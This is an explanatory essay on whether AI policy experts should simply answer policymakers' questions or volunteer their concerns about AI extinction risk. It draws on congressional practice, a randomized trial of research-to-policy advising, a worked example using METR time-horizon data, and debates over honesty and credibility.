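# Answering Policymakers' Questions or Pressing the Case on AI Risk: Advice for AI Policy Experts

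## What the advice says, who gives it and why officials need outside experts

Governments deciding what to do about artificial intelligence rely on outside experts from think tanks, universities and nonprofit groups. These experts brief legislators, legislators' staff and the officials who run executive agencies. Many of them follow a norm that they should answer policymakers' questions quickly and accurately, and should not press extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans, on someone who has not asked about it.

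Responsive advice is help that starts from a question or task the policymaker already has. Open advocacy is telling policymakers, without being asked, what one believes about AI danger and asking them to act on it, as the campaign group ControlAI does. People who defend the norm mostly base their argument on credibility, meaning a policymaker's willingness to rely on an expert's word and to ask again.

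No guide appears to state both parts of the advice as a single rule. People piece the norm together from career advice, from how a few institutions describe their own work, and from professional custom in Washington. Nearly all the written sources tell experts to be useful, but readers mostly infer the advice to stay silent about extinction, and some of the same texts conflict with it.

### Who asks, and why they ask outsiders

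In the US Congress, the question usually comes from a staffer, who works for a legislator or committee researching issues, drafting text and giving advice. Members spend only about a quarter of their time on policy and delegate the rest of the policy work to staff. In a member's personal office, the chief of staff is in charge and the legislative director manages the policy work. Under the director, legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects, while legislative correspondents answer constituents' mail and sometimes help an assistant with a bill. In a small House office, one legislative assistant may cover five or six areas, so the person who handles AI may also handle foreign affairs, finance and energy.

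Staff can become responsible for AI policy fairly accidentally. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. For *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023), its researchers heard of staff with some science background who ended up responsible for subjects well outside their training because colleagues assumed they knew more than anyone else in the room.

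Committee staff, about a quarter of the total, are better placed. They have titles such as counsel or professional staff member, cover fewer issues, stay longer and do most of the detailed work on legislation. Experts can usually expect sharper questions from a committee than from a personal office.

The questions from personal offices can be very basic. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account of meetings in 2023, describes the typical staffer as having "100 priorities" and being grateful that someone would explain what a large language model is. Since then, the pressure to legislate has grown faster than knowledge of AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (June 2026) quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, as saying that people on Capitol Hill come to him with no more direction than "my boss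 wants to do something on AI". That same month, two House members released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models.

Congress used to have its own office for this kind of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Over 23 years the OTA produced some 750 reports, along with quicker responses when a committee needed one. The heads of congressional committees requested the reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. This was a strict form of responsive advice, since no work began until a committee asked for it. Congress abolished the office, which by then cost $22 million a year, in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

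The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took on part of the old mission in 2019 with a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Companies fill much of the remaining gap. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million. Those totals cover all subjects, though AI takes a growing share. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These companies' employees understand the technology very well and have a stake in the rules. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a commercial interest in who may buy chips.

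Responsive advice is easy to justify because staffers need help and most of the people able to give it have an agenda. But Kosar also wants a broker who can help legislators "understand what they're not being told". That is hard to reconcile with a norm of answering what people ask, because a staffer cannot ask about a danger that nobody has mentioned.

Executive agencies present a different problem, because their staff are often specialists and their powers vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025, separates formal powers from informal ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can block exports of advanced chips. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company and sue it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has little money or legal authority, and works by convening agencies and setting their agenda.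 Most of the around 4,000 political appointees leave when a new president takes office, while career civil servants stay on.

An adviser therefore has to know what the official they are advising can do. Policy professionals teach newcomers to tailor their case to each agency. In an example from about 2022, someone seeking money for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) might stress bias in algorithms to the National Science Foundation and robustness to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This tailoring changes the emphasis but leaves open whether the researcher should also mention a belief that AI could kill everyone.

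In a parliamentary system like Britain's, the civil service develops more of the policy, so legislators' own staff face fewer of the technical questions.

### The written guidance

Jason Matheny gave the clearest statement of the duty to be useful when he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019. In Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, he said that "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply" and that CSET meant to keep pace with what policymakers needed. Matheny had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In Georgetown's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled making high-stakes decisions about new technologies in government with less analysis than he wanted, often because he had no time or could not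 reach the right expert. He wanted CSET to give his former colleagues the nonpartisan, data-backed work he had lacked.

In 2019, for example, Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, testified to a commission that Congress had set up to monitor the risks of dealing with China. As she told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, the commissioners sent questions in advance, and she drew her written answers from draft reports that CSET already had under way. She also came with a point of her own, that AI is a broad, openly shared set of methods and that a government will make bad policy if it treats AI as a gadget to lock inside its borders. Nobody had asked for this point, but it corrected an assumption behind the questions, and few people would call it a breach of the norm.

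Open Philanthropy funded this work out of concern about catastrophic risk. It explained its $55 million grant of January 2019 on a page titled *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The foundation thought that AI's effect on the world would depend heavily on whether policymakers had good advice, and it worried about accidents, arms races and a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. It also feared that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security, and it trusted the new centre to "communicate carefully". This comes fairly close to advice to hold back, but the reason is fear of premature regulation, not concern for credibility. A worry about regulating too early in 2019 is also a weak guide to what an expert should say in late 2026.

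Some experts may also leave out extinction because they are not alarmed about it, rather than out of tact. Matheny said in the 2019 Georgetown University interview that the AI systems of the day were too primitive to lead to "Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, and that people should worry more about how easily those systems broke. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, whatever he thought about later systems. Toner, by then CSET's interim head, said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI able to match people across the board is close. Analysts who do not expect such systems soon have less alarm to hold back. Toner added that the gap between testable and hypothetical systems had narrowed enough for CSET's evidence-based methods to apply, and that she was hiring someone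 to work on frontier AI.

The restraint comes mostly from career advice. Professionals who coach newcomers in Washington, many of them through the effective altruism community, count self-censorship among the skills the work demands, along with writing well and getting along with people who hold very different views. They recommend keeping a low profile online and warn about irreversible damage to one's reputation. One person went into journalism because policy work would have required more self-censorship than they could manage. Guidance on working in Congress similarly recommends learning what an office cares about before the meeting, looking for ways to help, and expecting to build coalitions with people one disagrees with or dislikes. All of this supports being useful and discreet, but the dangers it names are drug use, regrettable posts and unwise company, and readers infer for themselves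 that talk of extinction belongs on the list.

80,000 Hours gives a more direct reason for caution in discussing accidental harm. In the revised version of its 2019 article, it warns that when someone from a small community behaves badly in government, others from that community may find it harder to work there. It therefore urges readers to take great care not to burn "community capital". A junior analyst could read this as a reason not to bring up the risk of human extinction in a meeting about procurement. But in the same passage, 80,000 Hours says that thoughtfulness and honesty are among the most robust ways to avoid doing harm, and that scheming of any kind is dangerous, so its advice doesn't support hiding a belief in order to seem moderate.

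80,000 Hours' more recent career review, *AI policy in the US government*, explains that politicians lack the time to become expert in everything and rely on people they trust, so part of the job is to become one of those people. Its list of harms a newcomer might do by accident includes tying AI safety to one political camp, which would make the subject easier for opponents to dismiss. The next item is the opposite error, giving the impression, even implicitly, that the risks are lower than they are or that someone has them under control. An adviser who follows the norm too closely could give that impression.

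80,000 Hours recommends Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free site with more than a hundred guides, for practical detail on how institutions work, how to network and how security clearances operate. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the site and also places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies as fellows. The guides help people get into policy work and bear on the norm only indirectly, by teaching them how people in these institutions are expected to behave.

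The advice comes closest to being worded as a rule in *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re: how to talk in DC*, a discussion among people worried about AI. The first item in its proposed first draft is to share the existential stakes in terms the listener can follow. The draft also advises experts to listen to policymakers, be willing to enter their frame, and remember that "it's not your job to convince or persuade them". Experts who followed it would state the fear and then stop pushing, rather than leave the fear out.

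These sources are not fully independent, and their agreement about trust and usefulness partly reflects the views of one fairly small circle. Open Philanthropy launched CSET, gave it roughly another $47 million in 2021, and has been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET. The sources report what experienced people believe works, but none of them tests the advice.

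### Three jobs with different duties

Some of the argument over the norm comes from treating everyone who works on AI policy as if they had the same job.

A congressional staffer works for a member or a committee, nearly always on one party's side. A civil servant works for whichever administration is in office, and 80,000 Hours notes in its 2025 guide that the White House expects all its staff to advance the president's policies whatever they privately think. Government employees can still raise a worry in a memo or a meeting, and steering colleagues' attention is one of the more useful things they do, but they cannot use their jobs to run a campaign. Advice about self-censorship makes most sense for these employees, and much of it addresses people who want such jobs.

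A think-tank analyst has no formal power and no boss in government, and owes policymakers accuracy. Responsive advice, as its best-known practitioners give it, includes a good deal of contact that officials didn't ask for, as long as it concerns a decision they already face. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET has sought out the relevant policymakers from the beginning, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET's people asked officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do it. The administration had set the task, but might not have thought of those questions.

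An advocate's job is to press a case, including by lobbying and getting constituents to call their senators. In the same 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours argues that persistent advocacy can matter a lot for policies whose benefits are spread thinly over many people, and it admits that the line between advocacy groups and think tanks blurs in practice. Advocates can't do their job if they must never raise extinction risk unasked, but they owe listeners candour about who they are and what they want.

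People also move between these jobs. Congressional offices and new administrations hire from think tanks, and staff who leave government often return to them. An analyst who hopes to be a staffer in two years has a personal reason to avoid sounding strange, separate from any judgement about what the policymaker needs to hear. The career guides are explicitly career advice, so someone who treats their caution as a general rule for experts may also be adopting a job-seeker's incentives.

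## How to answer a question from a legislative or executive office

Staffers often send a short email with a question, a deadline and little explanation. Analysts, advocates and civil servants can all answer it in much the same way. Nobody has tested the usual steps individually, so the case for them rests on practitioners' experience, including one person's long account of his meetings in Congress, and on a randomized trial of a broader programme.

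### Before writing

The expert should first find out how the office will use the answer, and asking directly is usually enough. A member of Congress might want a line for a speech, a question for a witness or a reason to vote against an amendment, and the expert would select different facts for each. The office's powers matter too, because a recommendation that requires a new statute won't help an agency official who has to decide this week.

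The answer also has to arrive in time. In the summer of 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz offered a compromise to Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who had campaigned on children's safety online. It cut the ban to five years and added provisions to meet her concerns. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI quickly reviewed the text, concluded that it would not protect children as she had believed, and got their analysis to her before the vote. She abandoned the deal, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 to 1. Child-safety groups were pressing her at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the legal analysis mattered, but it would have been useless a week later.

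It also helps to know how far along the decision is. One practitioner's account divides a typical decision in central government into eight stages. Someone identifies an issue, and then researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it through reports and events. Officials start to monitor it, escalate it to senior leaders and get guidance on whether to act. They then write options with a recommendation, the leader decides, and officials carry it out. Most work on AI safety goes into the first two stages. The practitioner recommends going straight to writing the options, or even to drafting the law, because an idea loses accuracy and priority each time one group hands it to another, and because departments are short of people to develop it.

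That advice comes from one person's experience. An expert can skip to the options only if somebody else has already made officials care about the issue.

### Writing the answer

An expert should answer the question in the first sentence. A staffer with half a dozen subjects to cover may paste that sentence into a memo and read no further, and an official may have 15 minutes for a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The next sentence or two should say how confident the expert is and which parts are uncertain. The staffer's boss may repeat the answer in public and will have to take it back if it turns out to be wrong. Admitting a gap does the expert little harm by comparison.

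Some questions rest on a false premise, and answering them directly appears to confirm it. In 2019 many people in Washington believed that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. CSET's researchers used public documents to estimate that it had spent a few billion in 2018, roughly in line with what the US government was planning to spend. If an office had asked how to match China's tens of billions, the most useful reply would have been that China probably wasn't spending that much. CSET labelled its estimate provisional, which is good practice because policymakers need to know how confident an expert is in a correction.

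One page is a good limit for most replies, with sources attached for anyone who wants them. Formal advice to a political leader can run to about four pages, because it has to set out several options.

If the office asks for draft text, the expert should supply it. Staff can edit a draft or throw it away, but they get annoyed with people who bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to invent the solution. Drafting also forces the expert to decide who must do what, and by when. Nonprofit groups need to check the lobbying rules before handing over bill language.

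Finally, the expert should follow up once, briefly. If the staffer's next question falls outside the expert's field, the expert should refer them to someone better qualified. The staffer then gets a good answer and has a reason to trust an expert who admits not knowing something.

### Fifty to seventy meetings in 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus16, describes his work with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, in the spring of 2023. He was helping it respond to a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department. He wanted to ask policymakers how they would react to his ideas, and consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance about doing so. The vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person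 told him not to do it.

He went anyway, and held about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June. He got them by cold-emailing technology-policy staff a short message that introduced CAIS and mentioned the request for comment. He was impressed by how many replied, though he doubted that the same email would have worked for another subject. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or correspondents.

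He usually began by asking whether staffers had questions about AI or would like to hear about his work, and most wanted him to start. These meetings only partly fit the model of responsive advice, since he had also requested them and told staffers early on that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. After CAIS published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which he had helped draft, he cited that too. Then he paused for questions. Besides the basic questions about language models, staffers asked how many companies build the most advanced systems, what to do about deepfakes, and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. They often asked to hear more about extinction.

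He had feared they might laugh it off, but few did. Many seemed sincerely worried and were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem, but had no plans to do anything about it themselves. About 10% of offices said their member was keen to introduce legislation or play a central part in someone else's. Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation for the licensing scheme he was describing. He found about four people, roughly one for every fifteen meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

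His evidence that the meetings went well comes from a minority of cases, in which some staffers sent him their offices' drafts or further questions, some introduced him to colleagues, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in all. He is cautious about judging the rest, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and will not tell a visitor that he wasted their time. People with longer experience of Washington are even more sceptical, and say offices hire some staff for their skill at seeming to listen.

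Most of his regrets are about presentation. CAIS's response to the agency was more than 20 pages long, and he wished he had made it much shorter. He only started carrying a one-page summary halfway through. He also wished he had brought business cards, which staffers turned out to love, and draft legislation, because people seemed to take visitors more seriously if they had some.

He also regretted how he had handled loss of control, superintelligence and AI that improves itself. He had listed them among other dangers but rarely made them his main point, and he would probably emphasize them more if he did it again. Reviewing the account later, he wrote that officials no longer needed to hear that AI matters for national security. He recommended explaining specific dangers clearly, especially misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), and making concrete proposals,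 such as a memo asking a particular agency for a particular thing. He also advised people to argue from US interests, since American officials will judge any international agreement by those interests.

This is one man's recollection of a period when Congress was unusually curious about AI and few offices had settled views. His regrets about length and draft text fit the procedure well, but his regret about loss of control is harder to fit, because a person can follow every step and still leave out what worries them most.

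### A randomized trial in Congress

*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021), a study led from Pennsylvania State University, tested something close to responsive advice. It evaluated the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that at the time dealt with child and family policy. Its staff first interview a congressional office about its goals and the evidence it needs. They then match the office with a rapid-response team of researchers they have trained in how policymaking works and what the lobbying rules allow, and set up meetings. The researchers may write briefs, testify or supply bill language when an office asks, but they do not lobby. In Penn State's announcement of the results, Crowley said the method helps researchers give policymakers "rapid responses to their specific questions".

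An earlier pilot suggested that offices wanted this. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten participating offices made 79 requests for evidence.

In the full trial, Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either the programme or a control group that received publicly available research materials. They separately randomized 226 researchers to the programme or a standard training course. They surveyed the offices' staff at the start of 2019 and about six months later, and read the bills that the offices introduced. In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained language about research evidence.

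The offices in the programme were no more likely than the control offices to introduce a child and family bill. But 23.3% more of them introduced one with research language in it, and 20.8% fewer introduced one without. Their staff also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding an issue. The researchers found no difference in how much staff valued research for making a specific policy decision, or for defending and attacking existing proposals. This suggests that the help did more to change how staff thought about the subject than to inform the decision at hand, which some people consider the point of responsive advice.

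The trial also doesn't show that laws improved, because a bill could count as using evidence by calling for a study. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking*, an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott point out that behavioural-health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times more likely than others to become law. But a sponsor who takes a bill seriously is probably more likely both to cite research and to push the bill through, so the citation itself may have made little difference.

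The team that developed the programme also ran the trial and analysed the results. The trial tested interviews, training, matching and meetings as a package, so the results don't show which part worked. None of the offices heard from open advocates, so the results also don't show whether responsive advice works better than telling people what one fears. Still, the trial is decent evidence that asking an office what it needs, and then supplying it, changes what the office writes. Child and family policy also has a large body of research, whereas an expert on advanced AI will more often have to extrapolate from a trend.

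### A worked example

Suppose a staffer emails an AI policy expert at noon one day in early December 2026 to ask when AI will be able to do a week's work unaided. She needs the answer by 4 pm. The expert asks what it is for, and she says her boss wants one line for his opening statement at a hearing on jobs the next morning. He therefore needs a sentence that a witness can't contradict.

The obvious source is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Taking a working week as 40 hours, the simple projection is

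$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{40}{27}\right) \approx 3.6 \times 0.57 \approx 2 \text{ months},$$

which gives late January 2027.

A quick search would turn up a more dramatic answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models already complete tasks that would take a person about a work week. That doesn't fit well with 27 hours, and the expert probably can't reconcile the two by 4 pm. It makes sense to use METR's own figure and be ready for the staffer to have seen the headline.

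The projection needs several caveats. On tasks as long as its time horizon, a model fails half the time, and few employers would call that doing the work. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check. METR's staff also asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in tests on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

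The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The premise of the staffer's question is therefore doubtful, because completing a 40-hour benchmark task is quite different from doing someone's job for a week.

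The date is also uncertain, although the trend behind it looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that applies to the November figure, the true horizon could be from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, models could have passed 40 hours some time ago or could still be six months away.

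Recent forecasts give another reason for care. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Starting from the 12-hour estimate and assuming a doubling every 3.6 months, one would have expected more than 60 hours by late November, over twice what METR reported then. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but her original forecast looks pretty good.

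The expert can leave out some of what a specialist would want. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The staffer doesn't need this finding, because it matters for reading the history of the chart but has little bearing on a step from 27 hours to 40.

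A good reply, sent well before 4 pm, might read:

> AI may be able to complete some week-long software tasks early in 2027, but only about half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on November 20 that the best public models complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and if the trend continues, it will reach 40 hours around late January. I'm fairly confident in the trend but much less confident in the date. Models may be there already, or it may take until summer. Completing these tasks isn't the same as doing an employee's job for a week. Models do worse on work that needs judgment, and I don't know of a good forecast for that. In the statement, you could safely say, "AI can already complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person days, though not yet reliably."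 I've attached METR's report and can check the final wording tonight. For the effect on jobs, I suggest asking a labor economist, and I can introduce you to one.

A bad reply could use the same figures:

> According to METR, AI will be able to do a week of human work by the end of January and a month of work by the end of August. Progress is exponential. Most people don't know how little time Congress has left to act.

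The arithmetic is correct, but the reply presents a projection as METR's prediction and omits the 50% success rate and the restriction to software, so a witness could easily embarrass the member by correcting it. Whether an expert should add a warning nobody asked for is a separate question, but a careful warning could avoid these errors. A cautious expert can also fail the same staffer by replying at 5:30 pm with six pages on the history of AI benchmarks that include no date.

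### Signs that an answer failed

Staffers rarely complain about bad advice, so an expert has to look for indirect signs, most commonly that the office never asks a second question. One office's silence means little, because the hearing may have moved or the staffer may have changed jobs. If ten offices have each asked once and none has come back, the answers are probably too late, too long or too hard to use. The ten offices in the Penn State pilot averaged about eight requests each, although programme staff were encouraging them to ask.

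Experts can also check whether anyone used the text they sent. Bills, hearing statements and letters to agencies are mostly public, and comparing them with that text takes a few minutes. Most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their wording, so experts can judge their text by whether any of it got into a draft. If none of it ever appears, they may be writing for other experts or proposing things the office has no power to do.

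An answer does the most damage when the office has to withdraw a figure after using it. This can happen even to a careful expert, because sources change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anyone who had given an office the older numbers needed to send the new ones, preferably before an opponent did. Keeping a list of which figures went to whom makes this much easier.

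## Whether to raise extinction risk when nobody has asked

Suppose a committee staffer asks an expert whether AI companies should have to report security incidents. The expert has a good answer ready, and also thinks there is a one in five chance that AI eventually kills everyone. Experts who would leave that out usually have an argument about credibility in mind. They seldom spell it out, but it goes roughly like this:

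1. Officials rely on a small number of experts they trust.
2. An alarming claim that officials didn't ask for costs an expert some of that trust.
3. Lost trust is hard to regain, and the loss can hurt the expert's colleagues too.
4. An expert who keeps the trust can use it when an important decision comes.

If all of this is true, the expert should answer the question about incident reports and save the warning for later.

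### Testing the credibility argument

Officials and their overstretched staff clearly rely on people they trust. There is much less evidence that mentioning extinction reduces that trust. Someone who talked to AI policy people while evaluating grants in 2023 heard second-hand that a person in Washington had lost standing by admitting they feared an AI takeover. Orpheus16's meetings that year suggest the opposite. Neither report is strong evidence, since the first is a rumour and the staffers who met Orpheus16 may have been polite in the meetings and laughed afterwards.

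Policymakers' reaction to an unprompted warning probably depends on who gives it and what that person wants. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that cutting-edge AI had him "freaked out". A year later, while co-chairing the House's AI task force, he told a reporter that perhaps people should be scared, but that he would need to know what the harm was before he could legislate. He didn't seem to hold the alarm against anyone. Warnings are received worse when the speaker has an obvious financial interest. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress dismissed apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab, at a time when they deeply distrusted the largest AI companies.

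The worry about colleagues is known as "poisoning the well", and nearly all the policy people in those 2023 conversations shared it to some degree. In the typical story, some newcomers get meetings with staffers and propose a licensing scheme for AI without knowing which coalitions matter or what could pass. The staffers are polite to them but make fun of them later. Six months afterwards, an established group proposes something similar and finds that offices already associate the idea with fools. This seems plausible, but the newcomers did the damage by being unprepared, so the story doesn't show that a well-prepared expert would do the same damage with one sentence about extinction.

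Experts who stay silent about extinction risk can also lose officials' trust. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* and the discussion below it, Soares (2025) worries that experts who talk to officials only about AI-assisted bioweapons may exasperate them if they come back a year later to say that everyone is on track to die.

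The claim that an expert can use the trust later is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that there's a 50% chance that an important decision comes up while the official is still in the job, a 60% chance that the official then consults the expert, and a 50% chance that the expert speaks plainly after years of practice at holding back. The official would then hear the warning 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). Waiting could still be worth it if the official would listen far more carefully at that point, and the expert can do other useful work in the meantime. But if the moment never comes, or the expert never speaks, the trust won't have helped reduce extinction risk.

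Such a moment came in September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on the reaction to Anthropic insiders who had said that AI could end humanity. By the end of that week, dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). Advisers who had kept an office's trust may have found it very useful then, though this is hard to know because private advice leaves few traces. But insiders set off the panic by speaking in public.

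### Five things the expert could do

The choice is wider than speaking or staying silent. In the case of the staffer who asks about incident reports, the expert could do any of the following:

| What the expert does | What the staffer hears | Does the norm allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about extinction unless asked | Advice on deadlines and on what counts as an incident | Yes |
| Lists extinction among other risks | Reports could reveal cyberattacks, help with bioweapons, and loss of control, which could kill everyone | Yes, where the risks bear on the question |
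| Presents the policy through the listener's own concerns | Reports would give hospitals in the member's district earlier warning of attacks | Yes, if the expert believes it |
| States the belief once and returns to the question | "I think AI could kill us all, and I'm happy to explain why another time. On the deadline, I'd suggest 72 hours." | Strictly no, though many who follow the norm would accept it |
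| Conceals the belief when asked | "No, that's science fiction." | No |

Experts can easily go wrong when they list extinction among other risks. A staffer who hears a list of six dangers can't tell which one the expert actually fears. Orpheus16 came to regret mentioning loss of control without making it his main point.

Arguing from the listener's concerns is ordinary politics, but experts should only make arguments they believe. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends looking for policies that reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve some other goal a government has, and warns against bringing in safety policies under false pretences. An expert who thinks incident reports would do nothing for hospitals shouldn't say they would.

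Soares suggests a polite way to state the belief once. The expert begins with "you don't have to agree with me, Mr. Senator", gives their best understanding of the evidence, and offers to discuss the reasons whenever the senator likes and to work together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. This takes about 20 seconds. Someone who objects to pressing officials about extinction could reasonably accept it, since the expert then drops the subject.

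The norm of answering policymakers' questions doesn't permit experts to conceal their beliefs about extinction risk when asked, because it requires accurate answers. The credibility argument doesn't justify concealment either, because an official who later discovers it will have a good reason never to consult that expert again.

In practice, the line between not volunteering a view and hiding it can be hard to see. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, what risk artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know and listed things governments could usefully do either way. One critic thought this hid what Matheny believed. Another reader was disappointed by the answer but thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The second reader seems right, because many well-informed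 people really don't know. But an expert can be unsure and still say how worried they are, which is probably what Peters wanted to hear.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a more direct answer. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. An expert who does think AI might kill us should answer Crane just as plainly.

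### Is keeping quiet a form of lying?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) argue that people who hide a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false are lying, whatever their intentions. They had in mind people who privately thought that progress towards AGI should stop but publicly backed responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. These people reasoned that a stop was infeasible, and that asking for one would make others take them less seriously on feasible proposals.

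Leahy and Alfour also think this is bad strategy. Each expert who stays quiet to remain inside the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in politics without seeming extreme, helps keep the window where it is. They complain that people kept calling them a minority voice, partly because others who agreed with them wouldn't say so. They accept that an expert who starts being honest in public will suffer for it in the short term.

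The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying". Hiding a view may mislead people, the commenter wrote, but few would call it a lie, except perhaps by omission. Supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest either. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it's more likely to pass, provided they don't deny wanting $20.

Another reader pointed out that nobody would call him a liar for seldom mentioning that he takes iron supplements once a week, even though people who meet him wrongly assume he takes none. A third agreed that experts should say openly that AI could be catastrophic, but disagreed that they should all call for a pause. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it.

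These replies show that the definition is too broad, but they don't refute the objection. Nobody expects a new acquaintance to mention his iron supplements. But a staffer who asks an AI safety expert why a bill matters will reasonably assume that the answer includes the expert's main reason. If the expert mostly fears an AI takeover but talks only about bioweapons, the staffer will misunderstand the expert's views on something relevant to the bill. An expert who leaves extinction out of an answer about reporting deadlines hasn't misled anyone, because the staffer wouldn't assume that such an answer would cover it.

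### Officials who are more worried than their advisers

Soares's case is more practical than ethical. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that sanitised arguments tend to sound wrong. If an expert calls deepfakes an emergency but thinks they're a side issue, the argument won't quite make sense, for the same reasons the expert doesn't believe it. Listeners may then conclude that the expert is confused or hiding something.

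His best-known evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself until a superintelligence wiped humanity out, and he thought this could begin in as little as three years.

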